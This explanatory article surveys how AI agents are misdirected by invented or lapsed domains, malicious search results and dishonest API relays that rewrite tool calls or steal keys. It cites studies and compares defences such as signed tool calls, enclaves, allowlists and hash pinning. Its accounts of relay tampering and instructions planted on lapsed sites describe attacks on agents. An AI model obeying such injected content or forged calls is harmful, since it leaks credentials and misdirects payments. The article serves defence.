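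The companies' replies show how easily each can leave this problem to another. GitHub said the report "does not present a security risk" in its service, since anyone may create a repository under an available name. Cursor's bug bounty programme excludes prompt injection, and OpenAI and Anthropic ruled the report out of scope for their security programmes. Google filed a bug for its product team to evaluate. ClawHub agreed that there was a risk but noted that an attack would succeed only if its security reviews also missed the malicious skill. It was considering reserving the riskiest names and checking a skill's details before installing it.

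### Searching before fetching

The main remedy Spira and colleagues propose is for the harness to require a search before it fetches anything. In their tests of the coding agent Cursor with three models and five recent repositories, the agent found the right repository in 877 of 939 runs (93.4%) when it searched the web first, but in only four of 442 when it didn't. Without searching, it would do far better on famous old projects, which models can name from memory.

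The models did not reliably search unless they were made to. When told to copy a repository, Gemini 3 Flash searched first in 99% of runs and got 12% of the names wrong. When asked to print the command for copying it, the model searched in only 2% of runs and got 98% of the names wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, searched more often when asked to print the command. A user has no reason to know which wording is safer, so it makes sense for the harness to require a search first.

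Searching didn't always help. For one of the five projects, which shared its name with others, the models were wrong about half the time even with the most reliable wording. For skills, OpenClaw sometimes searched ClawHub and installed the top result without asking the user. Anyone can publish on ClawHub, so a result there is weaker evidence than the project's own website.

Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms could forbid two owners from using the same repository name, or register in advance the names that models are likely to invent. Forbidding shared names would disrupt the normal practice of copying somebody's project to one's own account under the same name. Netcraft calls advance registration impractical for web domains because the possible variations are endless. It seems more feasible for a single registry, which can reserve names for free.

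### Names whose owners have left

A search can also lead to a domain that nobody owns any more. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *Web Hole attack targets AI agents via abandoned sites*, the company AIR Security reported in October 2026 that its researchers had run about 2,000 queries that an agent might make and checked about 6,500 sites. They found 36 domains that were unregistered and available to buy, two of which came up in answer to ordinary programming questions.

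That is about one site in 180. A buyer would get the domain and the search ranking its previous owner earned, and could put instructions for agents on the page. Anthropic's rule against made-up addresses wouldn't help either, because the address came from a search result.

Antipov (2026), in *Домен умер, но поисковик о нём помнит*, points out that AIR describes a possible attack and offers no evidence of mass break-ins through lapsed domains. Antipov adds that the harm would depend on the agent's permissions. An agent that only summarises pages might give a bad answer, while one that can run commands might run the attacker's code.

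Buying lapsed domains is common. TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* cites a count by the security company Infoblox of roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered every day. Many of these purchases probably had nothing to do with AI agents, and some were probably innocent. But the count suggests that a lapsed domain with a good search ranking may not stay unclaimed for long.

### Do live search and newer models solve it?

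Live search removes many invented names. The clearest evidence for repositories is in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*. For packages, *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that giving models retrieved information reduced the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over the models tested. Some of those models were very small, with fewer than two billion parameters, so both rates are probably higher than a current commercial agent's.

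But an agent that searches can also pick up a wrong name from somebody else, without inventing one. In Netcraft's 2025 article, the AI search engine Perplexity did this when it was asked for Wells Fargo's login address and put a fake page first. The page was on Google Sites, a free hosting service, so its address was at a genuine Google domain.

AIR later measured this problem more broadly by sending 4,719 real queries from coding agents to eight search services (Faisal, 2026, *Every Major Search API Fed AI Coding Agents Malicious Content, Benchmark Finds*). All eight returned content already known to be malicious, in 0.8% to 2.2% of searches depending on the service. The test didn't measure whether agents would act on this content, and the malicious results weren't limited to lapsed domains.

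Using a newer model seems to help less than letting the model search. The package results barely changed between the best models of 2024 and those of early 2026. For repositories, a model trained more recently will know more projects, but users will also ask about projects that appeared after its training ended. Answering from memory, Claude Opus 4.5 was wrong about the recent repositories 72% of the time, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because it knew three of the ten. Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 runs in Cursor, where it could search.

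There is little evidence on how newer models handle web addresses, because Netcraft and Unit 42 both tested models from 2025 and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either test with models from late 2026. A newer model may be more likely to respond that it doesn't have the paper supplier's address instead of inventing one, which would be an improvement even if it gave no more correct addresses than before.

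Netcraft says in a later article, *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, that wrong addresses in AI answers increasingly come from current web pages. The company considers it "almost certain" that attackers will favour manipulating search results over registering names that models might invent. Netcraft sells protection against such attacks, but its prediction is reasonable, because an invented name catches only agents whose models produce it, while a page that ranks well can reach any agent that searches for the subject.

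Netcraft had already found one attacker promoting a false name this way. The attacker set up a fake service for the Solana blockchain that diverted payments, then advertised it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories. At least five developers copied the attacker's code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI coding tools. An agent following a rule to search first could have found those tutorials.

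## Can the path between an agent and its own model be tampered with?

The printing firm's agent contacts the paper supplier's server a few times while it pays an invoice, but it contacts its own model at every step. If those requests pass through a relay, the relay's operator can read the invoice and change the tool call that the model sends back. The agent's owner typed the relay's address into the harness's settings, so the operator doesn't have to hijack anything. The few relays that researchers have caught altering tool calls were all free or resold through online shops.

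### Why people use relays

Developers use relays to reach many models with one key and one request format, to switch models when one fails, and to pay less. Some use them because providers restrict direct access where they live or because direct access there is too expensive. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post about a study of 428 relays, describes relays ranging from cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock to resellers on online marketplaces. OpenRouter, a large commercial service, and LiteLLM, a program that companies can run on their own servers, fall between the two.

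Most agents can use a relay. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked at the 60 applications that send the most traffic through OpenRouter. A custom model address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those 25 let users supply their own key or address. The share may be lower among agents in general, since all 60 already used a relay, and some users who could add a relay never do.

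The harness opens one encrypted connection to the relay, and the relay opens another to the provider. An eavesdropper can't read the message on either connection. But the relay has to decrypt it to see which model it is for, so the relay holds the whole text in readable form.

The agent's owner chose the first relay but may not have chosen any behind it. In an example Crosley takes from the study, a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace. The reseller buys it from a wholesaler, the wholesaler sends requests through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter passes them to the company that runs the model. The developer configured only the reseller's address. Any of these relays can change a message, and the others cannot detect the change.

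### The agent executes what it receives

Luo and colleagues call this weakness the response-path integrity gap: "Alignment constrains what the model generates, but the agent executes what it receives". A model's reply has two parts, r = (x, c), where x is the text a person reads and c contains the tool calls the harness executes. The harness treats c as the model's output. This is reasonable on a direct connection, but with a relay in between, the harness can't check where c came from and will run any c that has the right format.

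In their experiments, altering the executable part of a reply often redirected the agent while the user's own task still appeared to succeed.

A guardrail on the provider's side would not help, because it checks the model's genuine tool call before the relay changes it. A guardrail on the owner's computer receives only the altered call. It has a slightly better chance of catching the attack than it would with a hijacked domain record, because an altered call may look odd. The harness also has its own copy of the invoice, so it could compare the payment address with the one printed there, but it has no original to check against when the model composed a shell command itself.

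### What 428 relays did

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays and 400 free ones. According to Crosley, who rewrote his post after reading the full paper, they opened an account with each relay and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where damage can't spread. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and new processes. A second agent reviewed anything suspicious. Liu and colleagues counted a tool call as maliciously altered only if the change made it run an attacker's command or install an attacker's software.

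They also sent bait through the relays, including Amazon cloud access keys, which they monitored for any later use, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The relay returned a maliciously altered tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Somebody used a planted cloud key | 0 | 17 |
| Somebody emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

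The paid relays look safer with keys, but there were too few of them to be sure. If keys sent through paid relays were misused as often as those sent through free ones (about 4%), a sample of 28 would still show no misuse about 30% of the time. The 17 cases don't necessarily mean 17 dishonest operators, since a key that passed through one relay may have passed through others behind it.

Most of the relays in the sample came from Chinese-language sources. The paid ones came from Taobao, Xianyu (another Chinese marketplace) and shops hosted by Shopify, and the free ones came from public communities. Liu and colleagues did not test OpenRouter or relays that serve large companies. Those relays can read and change messages too, but the study doesn't show how often they abuse that ability. It also doesn't measure how much traffic went through the nine relays that altered tool calls, so "2% of relays"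 can't be converted into a share of requests.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of a different part of the market, tested 20 relays with English-language websites in October, using GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. It confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies to requests for code and setup instructions. This is mildly reassuring, but a random sample of 20 would contain no relay that altered tool calls roughly two times in three, if such relays were as common in this market as in the earlier study (about one in 48). The requests were also short and harmless, contained no passwords or keys, and never led to an executed command, so a relay had less reason to interfere.

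Wu and colleagues did find other discrepancies. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. One relay returned 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a harmless placeholder tool that the researchers had declared. No such calls appeared when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. They couldn't tell whether the relays or something behind them was responsible, but a harness can guard against such calls by refusing any tool call when it has switched tools off.

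For the same request, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) than the official service did. A relay could produce this surplus by adding its own instructions to every request or by misreporting the count. The first possibility is more worrying for alignment, because the model would be following instructions that the agent's owner never wrote and can't see.

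In the first round, nine of the 20 relays also gave answers that differed measurably from the official ones for at least one of the two models. The cause could be hidden instructions, different settings, or a cheaper model answering under the expensive one's name. An owner who chose a model for its safety record could therefore be using a different one.

### Sessions that nobody was watching

Liu and colleagues also set up decoy relays with weak security on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. Strangers tried to get in more than 40,000 times, and some of them added the decoys to working chains of relays. Other people's agents then sent requests through the researchers' computers, probably without the agents' owners knowing.

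The decoys handled about two billion tokens. They received traffic from 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, across 398 projects or machines, and 99 passwords or keys passed through in readable form. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking a person for approval. Anyone in the researchers' position could have changed those commands before they ran. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

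The 91% figure comes from people whose traffic ended up in a chain of resold access, and they may be less cautious than other users. Still, it suggests that human approval can't be relied on to catch an altered call. Even an attentive person might approve one, because a relay that can change the command can also change the explanation beside it.

### When a trusted relay goes bad

Companies can avoid resellers by running their own relay, and many use LiteLLM for this. On 24 March 2026, somebody published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python registry PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code stole credentials and spread through clusters of servers.

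Anyone who installed LiteLLM during those 40 minutes could have used the right package name, the right registry and a valid certificate, and still received the attacker's code. LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it used when preparing releases. (Liu and colleagues describe the cause differently, as a mix-up between package names, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* repeats this. LiteLLM's own account, which Crosley's reporting supports, is probably the better guide.)

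Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server package were unaffected because it specified exact versions of the software it needed and didn't fetch the new ones. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* (2026) adds that its staff and an outside firm found no sign of tampering in the last 20 versions.

The attackers' code stole credentials, and these accounts don't describe it changing tool calls. But a relay is a good place to do either, because it holds the keys to every provider a company uses and all the company's agents may send their requests through it. Crosley also describes an unrelated flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let anyone with an account on a LiteLLM relay make it send those keys to a server they chose. A company that runs its own relay doesn't have to trust a reseller, but it does have to keep the relay up to date and protect the keys.

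### What coding agents do with an altered call

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested whether coding agents would stop an altered tool call themselves. They wrote 400 malicious calls, 100 each for running hostile code, adding bugs, leaking private data and installing compromised software. Their own relay inserted one call into each run of a programming task. They tried every call on three tasks, which made 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and settings.

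Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the malicious calls under any permission setting tested, including settings meant to restrict the agent or have a model review its actions. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, instructs the model not to change anything, but that instruction has no effect on a relay that writes the tool call afterwards. The automatic reviews failed because the review requests went through the same relay.

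Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions. The result of zero therefore applies to agents working alone, like most of those in the decoy study.

Across four models, the malicious calls reduced the share of programming tasks completed by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. An owner who judged the agent by whether it fixed the bug would usually have had little reason to suspect anything.

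### Checks on the owner's computer

An owner can add checks that don't depend on the relay. An allowlist blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each call for suspicious features. A separate model can also review each call before it runs, provided that the connection to that model doesn't go through the relay.

| Check | Altered calls stopped or flagged | Harmless calls stopped or flagged |
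|---|---|---|
| Allowlist, Liu and colleagues | 100% | 1.0% of harmless calls |
| Anomaly screening, Liu and colleagues | 89% of plain attacks, about half of subtler ones | 6.7% of harmless calls |
| Allowlist, Fu and colleagues | 31–44% | 30–44% of everything blocked |
| Review by a separate model, Fu and colleagues | 39–64% | 9–53% of everything blocked |

The two results for allowlists differ so much mainly because the teams tested different attacks. Liu and colleagues used synthetic attacks that downloaded or installed something, which is what an allowlist checks for. Many of the attacks in the other study did neither. For example, a call that adds a bug to a file may contain no domain or package name to check. Even the 100% result didn't hold for attacks designed with the allowlist in mind, which got past it every time.

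The last column also mixes two measures. Liu and colleagues report the share of harmless calls that a check blocked, while Fu and colleagues report the share of blocked calls that were harmless. The second measure depends on how common attacks are, and Fu and colleagues put an attack in every run. In 1,200 runs, their reviewer with the fewest false alarms blocked 745 altered calls and 74 harmless ones. If only one run in 1,000 contained an altered call, the same reviewer would block roughly 100 harmless calls for each altered one.

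The model reviews also have a practical difficulty. Fu and colleagues connected the reviewing models directly to their providers, because a dishonest relay operator could otherwise change the verdict. An owner who can do that could often connect the agent directly too, which would remove the need for a relay. The reviews make more sense for someone who needs a relay to reach one particular model but has direct access to another.

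Liu and colleagues also tested a tamper-resistant log of everything the harness sends and receives. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it can show which sessions used a bad relay and which keys need replacing.

### Signing the tool call

None of these checks can establish whether the model wrote the call. Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the part of each reply that the harness will execute. The idea comes from DKIM, which lets a mail system sign an email so that the recipient's system can detect later changes. Their scheme works roughly like this:

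1. A small program beside the harness signs the outgoing request. A matching program at the provider checks this signature, so the relay can't change the invoice on its way to the model.
2. When the model replies, the provider's program extracts the tool calls, in order and with their arguments, along with the reason the model stopped. It puts them in a standard form.
3. It signs a short statement, b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩. Here s and t identify the session and the turn, q is the request, c is the executable part of the reply, κ puts each in standard form, and H turns it into a short fingerprint.
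4. The program beside the harness computes the same statement from what it sent and received. It releases the tool call only if the two statements match and the signature is valid.

If the relay replaces pay.example.com with a thief's address, H(κ(c)) changes and the call never reaches the harness. Including the session and turn stops the relay from replaying a genuine call from an earlier payment.

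The provider signs a standard form of the reply, which ignores the order of fields and the spacing. Signing the whole reply would be simpler, but honest relays often change both, and that would break the signature. A relay can't get round the check by deleting the signature, because the program already has a record of which providers sign and rejects unsigned replies from them. The check works only if the provider's public key reaches the owner by a path the relay doesn't control, such as a direct connection to the provider's website or a trusted copy of the program.

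In tests on a widely used relay program, the scheme rejected every altered call. It wrongly rejected none of 694 genuine replies from one set of benchmark tasks. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to each model call, or 0.0167% of the 17.8 seconds the model typically took. The tests didn't cover replies that arrive in pieces or that a relay translates from one provider's format to another's, so the absence of false rejections is less certain for those. Luo and colleagues also ran the signing program themselves, so providers might encounter problems that didn't appear in the tests.

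A valid signature proves only that the tool call came from the provider unchanged. If a thief has hijacked the supplier's domain, the signed call to open pay.example.com still leads to the thief. The signature also doesn't cover the model's ordinary text, and it can't stop a relay from copying a password. Luo and colleagues offer an extra layer of encryption, which also needs the provider's help. It hides the message but leaves the model's name readable so that the relay can still forward it.

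No major provider seems to sign tool calls yet. Liu and colleagues found none that did in April 2026, and the MCP specification for agents' tools didn't include signing either. In November, Wu and colleagues wrote that signing was unavailable through the relays they had tested. Signing adds about three milliseconds to a call, so the delay can't be the main obstacle. Providers may have little interest in making resold access safer, though their customers' companies also use relays for ordinary reasons.

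### A relay that can't read the message

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protection that doesn't need the provider. Its system, AEGIS, puts the part of the relay that handles messages inside an enclave, an area of a computer that is isolated from everything else running on it. The hardware makes a fingerprint of the program in the enclave and signs the fingerprint. Software on the owner's computer sends nothing until this fingerprint matches that of a version the owner has approved.

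The relay's operator can still manage accounts and billing but can't read or change the messages. The operator also can't redirect them to a new address, because the approved program contains a fixed list of destinations.

Somebody has to read that program before approving it, so Xie and colleagues kept it to 851 lines. They planted ten faults in it to test how easy it was to review. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This is encouraging, but the trial was small, and a dishonest author would presumably hide a fault more carefully.

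AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, of which 3.7 came from ordinary relaying. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request. Unlike signing, AEGIS also protects passwords and keys from the relay's operator. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and other researchers have reconstructed text from such patterns. Xie and colleagues do not claim to prevent attacks on the hardware itself.

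The relay's operator has to adopt the system, and a thief selling cheap access won't. But an agent's owner could refuse to use any relay without it. The system also protects a message only until it reaches the next machine. One of the three services Xie and colleagues connected to was OpenRouter, which is itself a relay and receives the message in readable form.

When AEGIS contacts a provider, it relies on the same public certificates as any other program. An attacker who hijacked the route to the provider and obtained a certificate could therefore receive the messages and answer in the model's place. The KLAYswap attackers hijacked a route and obtained a certificate in this way for another company's server. Checking the provider's signature would expose the false answers, as long as the owner already had the right key.

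## What can an agent's builders check before it acts?

The printing firm can't lock its supplier's domain records or filter false routes on other people's networks. But its agent's builders control the harness, which can refuse a tool call regardless of what the model wrote. Most of the harness's checks compare the call with something it stored earlier. If it stored a name, the check catches lookalikes but fails once somebody hijacks the name. Hijacking a domain doesn't give the attacker control of a file's fingerprint or a bank account number, so a check that uses one of these can still work after a hijack.

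### Credentials tied to one domain

A password manager stores each password with the domain it belongs to and fills it in only there. It would fill in nothing at pay.examp1e.com, however convincing the page looked. An agent that has the password in its instructions can type it anywhere, as the agents in CredLeakBench often did.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, writes that Chrome's agent asks the user before Chrome signs in with a password from the password manager, and that the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. In an agent built this way, a dishonest relay couldn't copy a password from the messages it passes along.

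The password may still reach the model after the browser has filled it in. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) found that ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password field that showed only dots on the screen. A harness should therefore remove password fields from a page before the model receives it.

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys, a private one kept on the user's device and a public one kept by the website. At each login the device signs a fresh random value from the site. The signature also covers the site's domain, so a lookalike can't use the passkey. The genuine site never receives a secret that someone could steal and reuse. But passkeys usually require a person's fingerprint or PIN, which is awkward for an agent that works overnight.

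If a thief hijacks pay.example.com and has a valid certificate, the name still matches, so the password manager fills in the password. With a passkey, the thief gets a signature that works for at most one login, which is a much smaller loss than a password. Neither protects the $400 if the payment doesn't require a login.

Agents use access keys more often than passwords. The harness can store each key with one hostname and add it only to requests for that hostname, so the model never needs the key.

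### Lists of permitted destinations

A harness can block any domain that isn't on a list. This works well for an agent with a narrow job, such as paying 40 regular suppliers, because the list is short and ordinary code can check domains against it. It works badly for an agent that does research on the open web.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why ChatGPT doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites. A link can start at a trusted site and redirect to another one, so checking the first domain isn't enough. A strict list also causes many false alarms, so people learn to click through warnings.

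OpenAI checks the exact address instead. Its crawler records addresses on the public web and has no access to anyone's conversations. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for it in the crawler's index. If the address is there, the agent may load it. Otherwise the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning.

OpenAI's check, like Anthropic's rule for its web fetch tool, is meant to prevent leaks. A crawler is unlikely to have found an address that contains a user's private data. The check should also catch many invented addresses and some new lookalikes. It won't catch a lookalike that has been online long enough for the crawler to find it, or a domain that lapsed after the crawler visited it, because the index doesn't record who owns an address. OpenAI lists misleading pages among the things the check can't rule out.

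This check would annoy the printing firm because a supplier's payment link for a single invoice isn't public, so the genuine link would produce the same warning as a forged one. Some websites also ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and according to an OpenAI help page, ChatGPT then shows a confirmation prompt for every link to those sites.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a related protection called Safe Url. Safe Url tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks whether to send it. It also covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. According to OpenAI, most of the attacks it knows about fail earlier because the model refuses, but the post gives no rates for the refusals or for Safe Url.

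Google has a similar rule for Chrome that limits addresses written by the model to known public ones. Chrome also makes a new list of sites for each task. Parker describes a design with one set of sites the agent may read and a smaller set where it may click and type. A separate component decides which sites are relevant, and it doesn't read web pages, so text on a page can't cause it to add another site. The first release, however, tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well that process resists malicious input.

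Another model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Withholding that content is a sensible defense against prompt injection, but the critic can't detect a hijacked domain. Checking the domain against a list of approved domains doesn't help either, because the hijacked name is still on the list.

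### Keeping websites apart

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy since 1995. An origin is the combination of a web address's protocol, hostname and port, such as https, pay.example.com and 443. The policy stops a page from reading or changing pages from other origins, so a malicious page in one tab can't read a bank balance in another. The policy also applies to frames, which are pages displayed inside other pages, as many advertisements are.

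An agent can undo this separation because it may read both pages and write to either. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested how seven browsers with built-in agents handle this problem. In January and February 2026, they put up test pages on separate domains and manually gave each agent the same kinds of requests.

Four of the agents read frames from other origins: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Brave, Edge and Firefox did not, though Edge's agent freely read other tabs. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that a page could use the Atlas agent to steal content from another origin. Gemini, Claude and Comet had enough access for the same theft but refused the researchers' simple injected instructions. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection.

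For those four products, the separation between websites was therefore only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection. The tests recorded what the agents did, which doesn't always show what they were able to do, and the products have probably changed since. The paper's advice was to avoid such browsers for the time being. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that they "aren't ready for the public". (Microsoft, which makes Edge, paid for part of the research.)

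Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes SOPGuard, a working version built into the open-source browser BrowserOS. SOPGuard allowed no violations on its developers' own benchmark and made tasks take 2% to 6% longer. The developers found no significant loss of usefulness, so it may be possible to restore the separation without slowing agents much or making them much less useful.

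The policy mainly limits the damage when an agent is misdirected. If the agent opens a lookalike of the supplier's site, that page can't reach the firm's bank session in another tab. But the browser identifies sites by name, so it treats a hijacked pay.example.com as genuine and sends it any login cookies stored for that name.

### Fingerprints for downloaded code

A developer can list approved packages with the exact version and hash of each, and the installer will refuse any file that doesn't match. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the hash. For an agent, the harness would have to enforce the list and stop the model from editing it.

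Like a maker's signature on an update, the hash exposes a wrong file no matter which machine it came from. Specifying exact versions was enough to protect the LiteLLM customers who used its official server package in March 2026.

Most of the burden comes from updates. A modest program can depend on hundreds of packages. Somebody has to approve each new version, and security fixes have to wait for that approval. A maker's signature avoids some of this work because it covers future versions too, but then the firm has to trust whoever holds the signing key.

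Neither method helps a person choose the right package. A developer who approves a lookalike will keep getting that lookalike. A hash would have blocked the first malicious version of the false postmark-mcp package, but only until somebody approved that version.

### Addresses from the firm's own records

The printing firm's accounts should already contain its supplier's domain, phone number and bank account, and they are a better source for these than the latest invoice. The harness can use the invoice just to identify the supplier and take everything else from the accounts. In CredLeakBench, giving models the true domain to compare with prevented most leaks, but the models still had to make the comparison. They don't have to if the harness opens the address recorded in the accounts.

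The recorded web address is no help if somebody hijacks it. The bank account number is, because a thief who controls the supplier's website can't change the account number in the printing firm's file. If the harness pays by bank transfer and only to recorded accounts, the supplier's domain hardly matters. (The bank's own domain still does.)

An agent's memory is a poor substitute for the supplier file. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents mixed information from different websites in their chat history. They worry that an agent could recognise a fake bank page but keep its phone number in the history, and later give it to the user as the bank's. The agent should therefore be able to read the supplier file but not write to it.

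Somebody must add new suppliers to the firm's file and correct old entries, so a forger who can't bypass the file may ask the firm to update it. A request to change a bank account therefore needs more care than an ordinary invoice.

### Asking a person

Chrome's agent asks for confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and before it signs in with a stored password. Parker writes that the agent will also "try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message, and either ask permission or leave the last step to the user. The rule for sensitive sites uses a fixed list. Recognising a payment seems harder, because Google says it is still improving its handling of unclear cases.

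Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that users don't reliably notice or act on warnings, and that frequent prompts make them less careful. It therefore makes sense to prompt users rarely, and to do so when they can find information the harness doesn't have.

Suppose the firm gets 1,000 invoices a year, of which 40 list an account that isn't in its file, and one of those 40 is a forgery for $400. Phoning a supplier to confirm an invoice takes $5 of an employee's time. Checking every invoice therefore costs $5,000, while checking only the 40 costs $200 and catches the same forgery. These figures are invented, but payments to new recipients will usually be a small share of all payments and include most of the forged ones.

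The employee has to call a number from the firm's own records or another independent source, because the number on a forged invoice may belong to the forger. The harness should also write the approval request using the account number and amount it is about to send, rather than the model's description of them.

An employee clicking "approve" without making a phone call is a much weaker check, because during a hijack the employee would see the right supplier and domain, just as the model did.

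### Limiting what a mistake can cost

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so its software caps the refunds a worker can give. A harness can similarly cap each payment and the daily total. It can also give the agent a key that lets it create payments but not add recipients, and use a separate agent without any keys to read email.

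Narrow permissions reduce the damage from all five failures in the table below, and from failures nobody has foreseen. They don't stop a theft that they allow, and most useful spending caps would allow a $400 payment. Somebody also has to decide what permissions each agent needs and deal with the tasks that stop when it has too few.

### Directories of verified agents

Agents increasingly deal with other companies' agents, whose addresses they may never have seen. Several groups want to give those agents names that software can check. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem similar to the printing firm's. A payment agent must send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent, and an attacker has set up a lookalike with a valid certificate.

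Their system would work roughly like this:

1. The supplier asks a registration authority to register its agent under a domain, such as invoices.example.com.
2. The authority checks that the supplier controls the domain, with the same kind of test that certificate authorities use.
3. It issues an identity certificate for that version of the agent, in addition to the ordinary web certificate.
4. It records the registration, including a fingerprint of the web certificate, in a public log designed to expose any later alteration.
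5. The paying agent checks the web certificate. For more assurance it can compare the certificate with a fingerprint in a DNSSEC-signed record, and then with the one in the log.

The last comparison would help against hijacks like those that hit KLAYswap and Celer, because the attackers' newly obtained certificate wouldn't match the logged fingerprint. But a hijacker who controls the domain for long enough might also pass the authority's test. The authority must revoke the earlier registration if a different operator registers the same domain. This is correct when the domain has been sold, but during a hijack it would cancel the legitimate operator's registration. The log would at least preserve evidence of the change.

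The lookalike in the $50,000 example is a harder case for the design. The minimum registration requires a domain, a version number, an endpoint and a certificate request, all of which the lookalike's owner can supply. A Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code for a company, is optional. To spot the lookalike by its code or domain, the paying agent would already need a trusted record of the real supplier's. Courtney and colleagues leave reputation and audits to other services, which could score a newly registered agent lower.

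A simpler check is to verify the signature on an agent card, a file in which an agent's operator lists its endpoints and abilities. The Agent Name Service has an optional signed version of the card with a receipt from the log, so a reader can detect changes. The signature doesn't prove that the agent has the listed abilities, and a registered version number doesn't prove which code is running.

In *DNS for AI Discovery*, Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose DNS-AID, a system that puts an agent's endpoint and protocol in its owner's DNS records. The records can include a hash of the agent's description, and software must reject a description that doesn't match. Mozley and colleagues warn that an authentic record can lead to a malicious agent. Someone who takes over the domain's records could also replace the hash.

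None of this is a finished standard. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, started a project for DNS-AID in May. On 10 November it took in the Agent Name Service, with support from 11 organisations. The service's website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, offers code to try but describes the specifications as drafts under active development. *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) is a rival draft that would add new types of DNS record.

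The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on the subject in October. Its charter, IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), covers how software finds an agent and obtains basic public information about it intact. For now, it excludes managing agents' identities and judging whom to trust. According to the IETF minutes of a planning meeting in July, the engineer Eric Rescorla complained in the chat that the group would solve a problem that is "really easy and seems to map onto DNS" and had no plan for anything difficult. His criticism is fair, though a group with a narrow scope is more likely to finish its work.

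These directories mostly move trust elsewhere. With the Agent Name Service, the paying agent relies on the registration authority, the log's operator and still the underlying domain system. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that an authority and a log operator who collude could defeat the basic checks, and they propose publishing the log's fingerprint elsewhere to make this harder. The log is an improvement because outsiders can inspect it, but somebody still has to connect the domain to the company that delivers the paper. In 1982, Saltzer found no table that recorded this link.

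Courtney works for GoDaddy, which sells domain names, and CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points to the domain industry's commercial interest in the competing proposals. This interest may help explain why so many of the designs begin with buying a domain, though it doesn't make them bad.

### Which protection works against which failure?

In this table, "stops" means the check prevents the harm it covers, provided the check works and the stored information is right. The password rows cover stolen logins, the hash row covers downloaded code, and the bank account row covers payments by transfer. The last four rows depend partly or wholly on people other than the agent's builders.

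| Protection | Lookalike name | Invented or lapsed name | Hijacked record | Hijacked route | Dishonest relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password stored for one domain | Stops | Reduces | Does not help | Does not help | Reduces |
| Passkey | Stops | Stops | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| List of permitted destinations | Stops | Reduces | Does not help | Does not help | Reduces |
| Hash of approved code | Reduces | Reduces | Stops | Stops | Reduces |
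| Web address from own records | Stops | Reduces | Does not help | Does not help | Reduces |
| Bank account from own records | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops | Reduces |
| Approval on screen | Reduces | Reduces | Does not help | Does not help | Reduces |
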